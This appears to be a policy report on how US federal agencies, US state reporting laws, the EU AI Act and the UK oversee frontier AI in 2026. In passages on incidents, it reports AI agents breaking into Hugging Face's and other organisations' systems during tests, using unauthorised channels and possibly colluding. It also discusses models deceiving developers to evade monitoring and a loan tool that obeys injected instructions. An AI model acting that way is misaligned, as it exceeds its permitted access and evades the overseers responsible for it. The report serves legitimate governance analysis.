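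In 2026 the administration used this freedom often. In April, within days of Collin Burns's appointment as CAISI's director, the White House asked him to resign, reportedly after officials realised that he had worked for Anthropic. His successor left after three months. In June, the week after Trump signed the order, the National Cyber Director and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials took this as a sign that the National Cyber Director and his allies wanted more control over model evaluation, and complained that the order had set up a new group to do what CAISI already did. OpenAI and other companies argued for preserving CAISI's power.

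Accounts differ on how far the administration sidelined CAISI. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis and could not even communicate with other agencies. But according to the Hindustan Times article, CAISI was still evaluating models internally, and it took part in testing both Fable 5's safeguards and GPT-5.6. Most likely, CAISI kept or soon regained its technical work but lost its ability to speak publicly and much of its influence over what to test and what happened after the tests.

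In November the Associated Press reported that the centre, by then renamed CAISI, had no permanent leader and was no longer publishing its research. According to HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, staff were reporting informally to a White House office, and the centre's annual budget was $10 million. Informal reporting may get findings to powerful people faster, but it also lets those people decide which findings anyone else hears about.

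### Was it a reasonable use of the available powers?

In the government's defense, it had a serious worry and no suitable law. Ball severely criticizes what it did, but he calls its security concerns legitimate and agrees that something had to be done. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but Congress had given no agency that power, and the voluntary framework was two months away. If the Amazon bypass had been as dangerous as officials feared, a suspension three days after release would have been a success, and an agency that waited for a better statute would have looked negligent. Some observers had little sympathy for Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus's remark that a company that describes its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes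 it.

Critics mostly accept that the government needs some such power but object to how it used this one. Ball complains that nobody, including the officials granting permission, knew what a company had to do to get it. He also argues that delay is unusually expensive in this industry because developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab described the result to Fortune as a "backdoor licensing regime". The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call rule by executive pressure "presidential regulation". *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) summarises their argument that it is less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rulemaking.

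The Cato Institute worries most about abuse. With no threshold to meet, no duty to publish reasons and no appeal, a president could remove a model because its answers seem "too woke" and call it a security risk. The choice of export law makes this worse. Congress exempted decisions under the export control statute from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies normally challenge an agency's reasoning in court. (A company could still bring a constitutional claim.)

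Suspicion of bad faith was common in June because the administration was already feuding with Anthropic. The company had refused Pentagon contract terms allowing its models to be used for "any lawful purpose" because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. The request to OpenAI two weeks after the directive is some evidence that hostility to Anthropic was not the only motive. It is also evidence of uneven treatment, because the government talked to OpenAI before its launch but sent Anthropic a legal order after the launch had happened.

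While both restrictions were in force, Ball predicted that the government would refuse every release until it had some safety standard. It relented on both models within weeks, without a public standard. That outcome was better for the companies than he feared, and it undercuts the idea that Washington had permanently frozen releases. But it supports his main point, because only the state of the negotiations had changed, apart from the addition of one new classifier, and another developer could not learn from either case what would be enough next time.

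According to Anthropic, the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release, and the company had openly warned that nobody could make them perfect. The government then acted in response to a bypass of those safeguards that Anthropic considered narrow. Officials may have known something the company did not, but outsiders have no good way to find out, partly because the federal body that used to publish assessments of models had just been told to stop.

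Anthropic has since started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging such bypasses. It would score how much capability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. A shared scale would make government decisions more predictable, though it would be better if the companies being judged did not write it.

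### What the autumn arrangements added

Between August and October the White House produced several new documents and one new body. None of them added a legal power over developers.

The June order's testing framework was due by 1 August, and Cato lists a White House evaluation framework among the measures adopted during the year. Any framework under that order is voluntary. Cato objects that the administration renounces pre-release vetting while keeping informal ways to get the same result.

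On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company undertakes to:

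- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack into systems;
- empower an internal team to check that these controls work;
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

These controls are sensible, and the first covers training as well as release, which few American rules do. But the reports go to the company's own board, and the text does not require anyone to send them to the government. The accord also created no regulatory requirement, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

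Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act might give the commitment some force. It prohibits deceptive practices, and a company that publicly promises audits and then skips them may be deceiving its customers. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* regards this as a clever way to make self-regulation enforceable while leaving companies free to choose their auditors. The FTC, which is reportedly already investigating OpenAI, could punish a broken promise, but it would have no case against a company that kept every promise and still built something dangerous.

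The "Super Intelligence Force", which some reports call a task force, followed on 4 October. Trump's announcement, printed in full in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026), gives the Force the task of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" and mentions no power to test, fine or stop anything. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the Force, and FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson is one of the vice chairs. It reports to the president and the White House chief of staff. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority the role would have, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

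The Force's reported charter partly answers him. The Force must deliver a report within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that it is to recommend ways of strengthening the federal response under existing authorities, and to treat industry as the main manager of risk. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that it is also to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass their safeguards. The administration was still asking this in October, which suggests it can compel developers to tell it little.

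Scott Kupor, another vice chair, wants more than self-reporting. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggests that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. That would give officials real authority, but Kupor did not say which statute would grant it. Several bills in Congress would grant it, though none had become law by early December.

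### What federal documents cover

Most federal agencies deal with AI through the industries they already oversee. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, a September 2026 study, found that federal documents about AI cover sectors unevenly. It examined 684 enacted and proposed documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The study used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to grade how fully each document covered 14 sectors and 24 kinds of risk, after comparing several models with human reviewers on six documents. A document got the top grade for a sector only if it described specific measures in some detail.

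| Sector | Documents that mention it | Share of those with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 (61%) | 68% |
| Public administration | 392 (57%) | 69% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 (25%) | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 (14%) | 39% |

The researchers then compared this coverage with a survey of 272 experts, who had rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5 over three rounds in late 2025. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, then calculated the divergence by subtracting the share of documents on a given risk that also mention the sector. For example, experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud and manipulation (5, rescaled to 1), but only 20% of the documents on that risk mention finance, so the divergence is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Finance had the largest overall divergence, and its median rating was the maximum for 17 of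 the 24 risks.

Coverage of the risks most specific to frontier AI is also limited. Of the 684 documents, 123 mention AI with dangerous capabilities, and 40 of those set out detailed measures. Only 38 mention AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, 10 of them in detail. Nine mention risks from many AI systems interacting, one of them in detail.

These figures measure attention and don't rank how badly the government regulates each sector. The collection leaves out general laws, so it doesn't count a bank regulator's broad powers over risk management. The method gives most sectors a positive divergence, because experts gave every sector fairly high ratings and no sector could appear in every document. Bills that failed also count as much as bills that passed.

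Under the same method, the June order would count as attention to finance and health care because it directs CISA to help community banks and rural hospitals get defensive AI tools. That help may well make the banks and hospitals safer, but it would give their regulators no additional power over AI developers.

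## State reporting laws and incidents inside AI companies

Three states have passed laws that require frontier AI developers to report certain dangers to a public office. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws will give state officials information that federal agencies mostly get only when a company volunteers it, but the officials' power to act on that information is much narrower.

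### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) supplied definitions that the other two states largely copied. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

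Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- an outsider or insider accesses, alters or steals the model's weights without permission, and somebody dies or is hurt as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model, and somebody dies or is hurt;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

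Only the last of these can give an early warning, because the others require the harm to have happened already.

Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. Roughly every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
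| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after establishing that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened |
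| Who receives internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | The same new office | The emergency management agency |
| Who can sue for breaches of the reporting and safety duties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
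| Who can order a model stopped | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states cut the deadline to 24 hours. That report goes to whichever authority is appropriate, such as the police, so the developer has to work out whom to call during the emergency.

The penalties in the table apply only to large developers. Smaller companies must also report incidents, but these provisions set no fine for failing to do so. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

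An attorney general can sue over missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and a company's failure to follow its own framework. The last ground is the closest any of these laws comes to controlling what a developer does with a dangerous model. If a framework commits the company to pause under some condition and it doesn't, the state can fine it. But the company writes the framework, and it can weaken the commitment as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

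New York and Illinois also have a filing requirement that resembles a licence. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the office that receives it has no stated power to reject it because a model is dangerous. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would enforce the law against unregistered companies.

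None of the three laws gives anyone the power to order a stop. They leave other laws in force, so an attorney general could, for example, seek an injunction under a consumer-protection statute, but would have to prove a violation of that statute.

California deliberately retreated from a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and describes its approach as very light-touch. Supporters can reasonably answer that a reporting law is better than a stronger bill that fails to pass.

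### Does California separate seeing from acting?

California largely divides visibility and authority between two offices, since companies report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services and only the Attorney General can sue. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives, but the law gives it no power to fine a developer or demand the documents behind a report. It may pass a report to "appropriate state agencies", which presumably include the Attorney General, but it has no duty to do so. If a company reported an incident late, on the fortieth day, the Office of Emergency Services could see the breach but not punish it, and the Attorney General might not learn of it.

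Employee reports give the Attorney General one source of information. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but it does not name the Office of Emergency Services as a recipient. The Office of Emergency Services could therefore have the company's account of an incident while the Attorney General has an employee's, and neither would have to share its account with the other.

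New York's law goes a little further. Its new office "shall consider" sending reports to the Attorney General and can write rules that require companies to report more, including what happened after an incident. The state has also launched an evaluation centre at Binghamton University, which will work with the office to review companies' frameworks. The centre should help with interpreting warnings, but it cannot order companies to do anything either.

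The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sends incident reports to the emergency agency and the Attorney General at the same time, so no referral is needed. This is better than California's arrangement, but the separation of offices explains little of the gap between visibility and authority. If a developer promptly and honestly reported that its model had been deceiving its monitors, and nothing in its framework required a pause, the Illinois Attorney General would know everything in the report but have no case under the act. California would be in the same position even if it merged its two offices.

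The California Legislature wrote in its findings that incident reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". New York's version of that sentence mentions only monitoring, which describes both laws more accurately.

### Sharing reports with other governments

State officials who receive a warning may want to pass it to the federal government or to another state. All three laws allow some sharing but don't require it, and they differ in what officials can send and to whom.

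In California, either office may send incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The law does not list other states, so they could receive reports only if a court read "state agencies" very broadly. Before sending anything, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Illinois law allows nearly the same recipients and gives officials the same instruction.

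The quarterly summaries about internal use are not on either state's list of documents that officials may forward. California also tells its emergency office to give access only to staff with a specific need to know. These limits are reasonable because a summary of a company's most dangerous unreleased models would be valuable to thieves. But they also make early warnings harder to share, since the summaries are the only routine reports that could reveal a risk before any incident.

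New York's law is more permissive. Its office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" after weighing matters such as severity and the need to coordinate. The office may also consider trade secrets and security but doesn't have to.

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using this freedom to share frontier AI safety reports between states through a secure platform that financial regulators already have for exchanging confidential material. The proposal suits New York because the legislature put the state's AI office inside a financial regulator. Developers would file with New York as usual, the office would decide which reports to share, and officials in other states would read them on the platform.

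The RAISE Act seems to provide a legal basis for New York to share incident reports with other states, because its phrase "other governmental entities" has no geographical limit. The act also exempts the reports from New York's public-records law, even after the state passes them on. A state with no frontier AI law of its own could therefore learn of a serious incident from New York rather than from the news.

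The proposal would leave several problems unsolved. New York's exemption does not bind other states, so a state that received a report would need its own grounds for refusing a public-records request. California and Illinois could read New York's reports but might be unable to share their own. The office could decide not to share a report, and it would have nothing to share about a model with no connection to New York. Most importantly, states would gain visibility but no new authority over the developer. An official in Ohio or Texas who read an alarming summary could still usefully warn local hospitals and utilities.

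The three laws also contain an option that could open a new gap between state and federal government. If a federal reporting standard is at least as strict as its own, California may let developers follow that standard instead, even if the reports never reach California. Breaking the federal standard would then violate California law, and the state Attorney General could sue. A federal agency would have the visibility and a state official the authority, with no duty on the federal agency to tell the state anything. Illinois has a similar provision but insists that the federal rules include independent audits. New York avoids the problem by requiring developers to send its office a copy of each federal report at the same time. (Some bills in Congress would pre-empt parts of state law altogether.)

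### What the laws miss inside a company

The quarterly summaries make these laws unusual, because most AI rules apply only to released products. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared SB 53 and the RAISE Act with the EU's rules and a federal bill. They found the two state laws the most explicit about internal deployment, but still identified three gaps.

First, the laws' scope is unclear. Both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company needs no public transparency report. A developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to how many staff use the model, how long they use it, or how much the company relies on the results. A model can also gradually go from experiment to everyday tool without anyone deciding to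 deploy it internally.

The second gap comes from the reporting timetable. Companies can change an internal model every day because no customers need it to stay the same. In Kwon and Casper's example, a developer assesses a system in January, then spends February fine-tuning it and connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be much more capable, but if each change looked minor under the company's own criteria, the developer has no duty to disclose them before the next quarterly summary. The developer can also turn one assessed model into several variants and develop each separately.

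The third is verification. The state receives summaries without the test data or incident logs behind them, and neither law gives officials an independent way to check them. New York requires developers to register, so the state at least knows which companies to watch, but the register does not show which models they are running internally or what those models can do. California has no equivalent requirement.

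Kwon and Casper are cautious about the remedy because the same use of a model can be both research and ordinary work, and a rule that covered all of it would burden harmless experiments. Such a rule would particularly burden safety researchers, who often need to work with models that have no safeguards.

Illinois's law, which came six months later, addresses part of the verification gap. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes this as the first such requirement in any state. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result.

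The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, but a company can comply fully with a weak framework. The company may also remove trade secrets and sensitive security details before the report goes to the state, and the law allows those redactions even if officials ask to see more. The private auditor will therefore see more than the public officials who are supposed to act on the audit.

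### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, during tests of several models' hacking abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally. The models were running with reduced safeguards and communicated through unauthorised channels.

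Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks before the breach, which fits the unauthorised traffic in May. The public learned of the breach from the victim. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an automated hacking system had broken in, and said it did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own.

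The outside world found out because the agents reached another company, Hugging Face, which raised the alarm. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's network, outsiders would have learned of the incident only if OpenAI or one of its employees had disclosed it.

#### Did California law require a report?

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. Under it, an intrusion that injures nobody and causes less than a billion dollars of damage can qualify as a critical safety incident only under the fourth type, which covers a model deceiving its developer. Each part of that definition is open to dispute. The agents certainly subverted OpenAI's controls, but using an unauthorised channel is not obviously a "deceptive technique". The incident also took place during an evaluation, and the law excludes evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour. OpenAI could argue that a test of hacking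 is bound to elicit hacking, but California could reply, more convincingly, that the test was not designed to make models deceive OpenAI or attack a third party. The state would also have to show materially increased catastrophic risk.

A cautious lawyer would probably advise a company in this position to report. But the company is the first to judge whether it must, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand the evidence behind that judgment.

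The two states also set different deadlines. A company that discovered such an incident on 16 July would have until 31 July to tell California, whereas New York's rule, had it been in force, would have required a report by 19 July. California's reporting period starts when the company discovers the incident. New York's can start before the company has reached a conclusion, once it knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. It is debatable whether the traffic in May would have been enough to start New York's period, but the rule at least gives a company a reason to investigate odd signals quickly.

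The public cannot easily tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing annual reports in 2027, but it must anonymise and aggregate the information. This confidentiality protects companies that report honestly, but it also makes it hard for anyone outside the state government to judge whether the system worked in its first serious test.

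#### Who investigated, and who could have acted

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had itself deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it.

Much of the early pressure for information came from private researchers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had posted a list of 13 points for investigation, including whether the models had colluded. OpenAI then brought in Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Greenblatt and two METR staff members worked on site at OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's summary, reposted by beSpacific as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions apart from what they noted in the text. When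 the findings came out on 26 August, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still found matters that OpenAI had not disclosed.

This was serious scrutiny, and OpenAI deserves some credit for allowing it. But the investigators had visibility only because the company agreed to it. They had no authority, and another developer could have refused to let them in.

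Several public bodies had some possible jurisdiction:

- *California's Attorney General* could seek a penalty if OpenAI had failed to make a required report, misled the public about its risks, or broken its own framework.
- *The Federal Trade Commission* may get a fuller view than any state office through its reported investigation of OpenAI. But its rules on unfair or deceptive practices are an awkward fit for a model that OpenAI never sold.
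- *The Commerce Department* could have tried export controls, as it had against Anthropic in June, but OpenAI's American staff could still have continued the tests.
- *Federal prosecutors* can charge people who intentionally break into computers. That law is hard to apply if nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to attack Hugging Face.

Each of these powers depends on a past violation or on something other than the danger itself. None provided a clear legal basis for ordering OpenAI to switch off an internal model on the day somebody recognised the problem. CAISI, the federal body with the most relevant expertise, could have examined the model only with OpenAI's agreement.

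From January, the same incident would also raise questions under New York and Illinois law if the model had a sufficient connection to those states. OpenAI would then have to consider three similar definitions and two deadlines. More officials would probably hear about the breach, and sooner, but OpenAI would still decide whether to shut the model down.

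## The European Union and the United Kingdom: two opposite arrangements

No American official had a clear legal power to make OpenAI switch off the model that broke into Hugging Face. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market and fine it for refusing, but it is unclear how far its powers apply before the model goes on sale. In Britain, by contrast, government researchers test frontier models before release but cannot make a developer delay it.

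### How the AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems, meaning products that use AI, such as a chatbot or a tool that scores loan applications. Under Article 88, only the Commission may enforce the rules on models, and it does so through its AI Office. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text, which gives the Commission four main powers over a model's developer:

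- *Information (Article 91).* The developer must hand over documents and answer questions.
- *Evaluation (Article 92).* The AI Office can test the model or appoint experts to do so, and can demand access to it, including the source code. It must first consult the AI Board, a committee of member states.
- *Measures (Article 93).* The Commission can request safeguards, or request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
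- *Fines (Article 101).* The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request under Article 93. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million. A first violation of any of the three American state laws carries a penalty of at most $1 million.

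Article 93 also differs from the American laws because it addresses the danger itself. The Commission can require safeguards when an evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, even if the developer has fully followed its own safety framework. A withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate", but a company would probably go to court over a recall ordered without a prior evaluation.

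National authorities supervise most AI systems. Under Article 79 they can order a company to correct a system that breaks the rules or take it off the market, usually within 15 working days. For high-risk systems that banks use in their financial services, Article 74(6) normally gives this job to the authority that already supervises the bank. Supervisors of large eurozone banks should send the European Central Bank (ECB) any relevant information.

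### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. The AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising a system when the same company or group also made the underlying model, so one supervisor can deal with both a developer's chatbot and the model behind it. The Office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Even when one company made both the system and the model, national authorities still supervise several categories, including systems in critical infrastructure and high-risk systems that financial institutions provide.

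*Europe's new AI Act threatens supervisory 'chaos' for banks* (Clancy, 2024) reported a policymaker's warning that the Commission's new role could conflict with the ECB's supervision of the models banks use. The final arrangement, with its exception for finance, reduces that overlap but leaves the bank's supervisor without power over the developer.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Its powers over models do not include a right of entry. In any case, an American developer may do all its training and testing outside the EU.

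The Omnibus also delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which now apply from 2 December 2027 or, for AI in regulated products, from 2 August 2028. Until then, a bank supervisor has a role under the AI Act but few AI Act rules to enforce, though it can still use ordinary banking law.

### How a warning reaches the AI Office

| Who raises the matter | What it concerns | What the AI Office must do |
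|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel (Article 90) | A model that may pose a concrete risk at EU level | It may use its powers but has no duty to act |
| National authority (Article 88(2)) | A model | No stated duty to reply |
| National authority (Article 75(2a)) | A system that the AI Office supervises | Say within four months whether it will act, and give reasons if not |
| National authority (Article 75(3)) | Missing information about the model behind a high-risk system | Supply what it considers relevant within 30 days |
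| Company that builds on a model (Article 89(2)) | A suspected breach by the model's developer | No stated duty to reply |

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can send the Commission a "qualified alert" before anyone has shown a breach. This makes the alert the route best suited to frontier risks, but the Commission is not legally required to respond.

The four-month rule, which the Omnibus added, is a form of comply or explain. It covers only AI systems, and it is slow. If harm takes 30 days on average to occur and the AI Office uses all four months just to decide whether to act, the earlier formula for delay gives a chance of e^(−120/30), or about 2%, that the harm has not happened by then. The AI Office is supposed to reply "without undue delay", so four months should be the worst case.

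Individuals have narrower routes for reporting breaches. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the public complaints tool excludes breaches of the rules on general-purpose models. A developer's employees and contractors can report such breaches anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. They are probably the most likely to know of a danger the company has not disclosed.

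### When the model and the application both contribute

Suppose a bank assesses loan applicants with a tool that a software company built on an American developer's model. Applicants discover that the model obeys instructions hidden in the documents they upload, and the bank lets the tool approve loans without human review. Both the developer and the bank are partly at fault.

Once the high-risk rules apply, the bank's supervisor can order the bank to add checks or stop using the tool. To find out how far the model caused the problem, the supervisor may need information that only the developer has. If it can't get this itself, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. Only the AI Office can make the developer fix the model, though the supervisor can ask it to. In the meantime, the supervisor's order makes only one bank safer, and banks in other countries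 may be using different tools with the same weakness.

If the developer had built the loan tool itself, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool, though the bank would still answer to its national supervisor. The amendments therefore help most when a developer sells its own products, and much less when other companies build on its models.

### Does the Act fit AI agents?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act fits agents poorly. The Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company in the supply chain has a distinct role. Agents strain these assumptions because they choose their own steps and use outside tools. An assessment of an agent in one setting can therefore be a poor guide to how it performs in another. In one experiment, an agent running a vending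 machine in Anthropic's offices did the job much better after some improvements, but the same system then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

They also argue that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, so the strictest rules for systems may not cover them. They criticise the division between national authorities and the AI Office because it makes it harder to determine who is responsible for an agent and could delay intervention. However, they find that the voluntary Code of Practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act, calls for extensive measures against misuse.

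The European Commission has not really answered this criticism. Earlier in 2026 it described its thinking on agents as "only preliminary" and pointed to its monitoring and to a tender for help evaluating agents' safety. The Omnibus partly addresses the problem, since a developer's own agent now usually has one supervisor, but an agent that another company builds on the developer's model still has two.

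### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission's enforcement powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December it had publicly used only the mildest of them.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of questions about safety, security and outside evaluation, and another for more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

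The Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in October about their agents' break-ins. Anthropic had disclosed in July that Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during tests, after a misconfiguration gave them real internet access. The Commission then asked follow-up questions, including how many incidents there had been and whether they affected the EU. It received replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information.

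Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not opened a formal case over the year's most prominent AI incidents. This is weak evidence about how it would handle an emergency, since OpenAI had already shut down the research model. But the AI Office has limited capacity. In the spring, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Omnibus promises "adequate resources" without specifying an amount.

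Enforcement also carries political risk. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump said the EU would pay "a very big price". If the Commission backed away from a dangerous model on the market for this reason, it would be failing to use authority it has.

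In November, several civil-society groups published an open letter urging EU leaders to support every enforcement step, up to fines and removal from the market. The letter also complained that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

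#### Does the Act apply before release?

Sources conflict on whether the EU's rules apply before a model is released. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But a Commission official later said that it would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which reported the remark, predicts that the companies will contest even that reading.

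The EU AI Act can be used to argue both for and against Commission authority over internal deployment. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from development. According to Bloomberg's sources, the summer's incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the courts agreed, the Commission would have some authority over internal deployment, but if they took the exemption literally, it would have to wait until a model was released or escaped before it could act.

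### The United Kingdom: tests without orders

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government's science and technology department. Like CAISI in the United States, it tests models under voluntary arrangements with developers. No statute gives it the power to demand a model, require a safeguard or delay a release.

AISI can still learn things that a regulator reading company reports would miss. In July 2026 it disclosed nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. AISI saw these events because it ran the tests. It could stop its own tests and publish what happened, but it could not order a developer to change the model.

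The British government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models. It had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025, and Britain still appears to have no such law. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a July 2026 paper by British legal scholars, compares four regimes. The three British ones, which cover online platforms, data protection and financial services, are aimed at organisations that use AI. The fourth, the EU's AI Act, is included for its rules aimed at developers.

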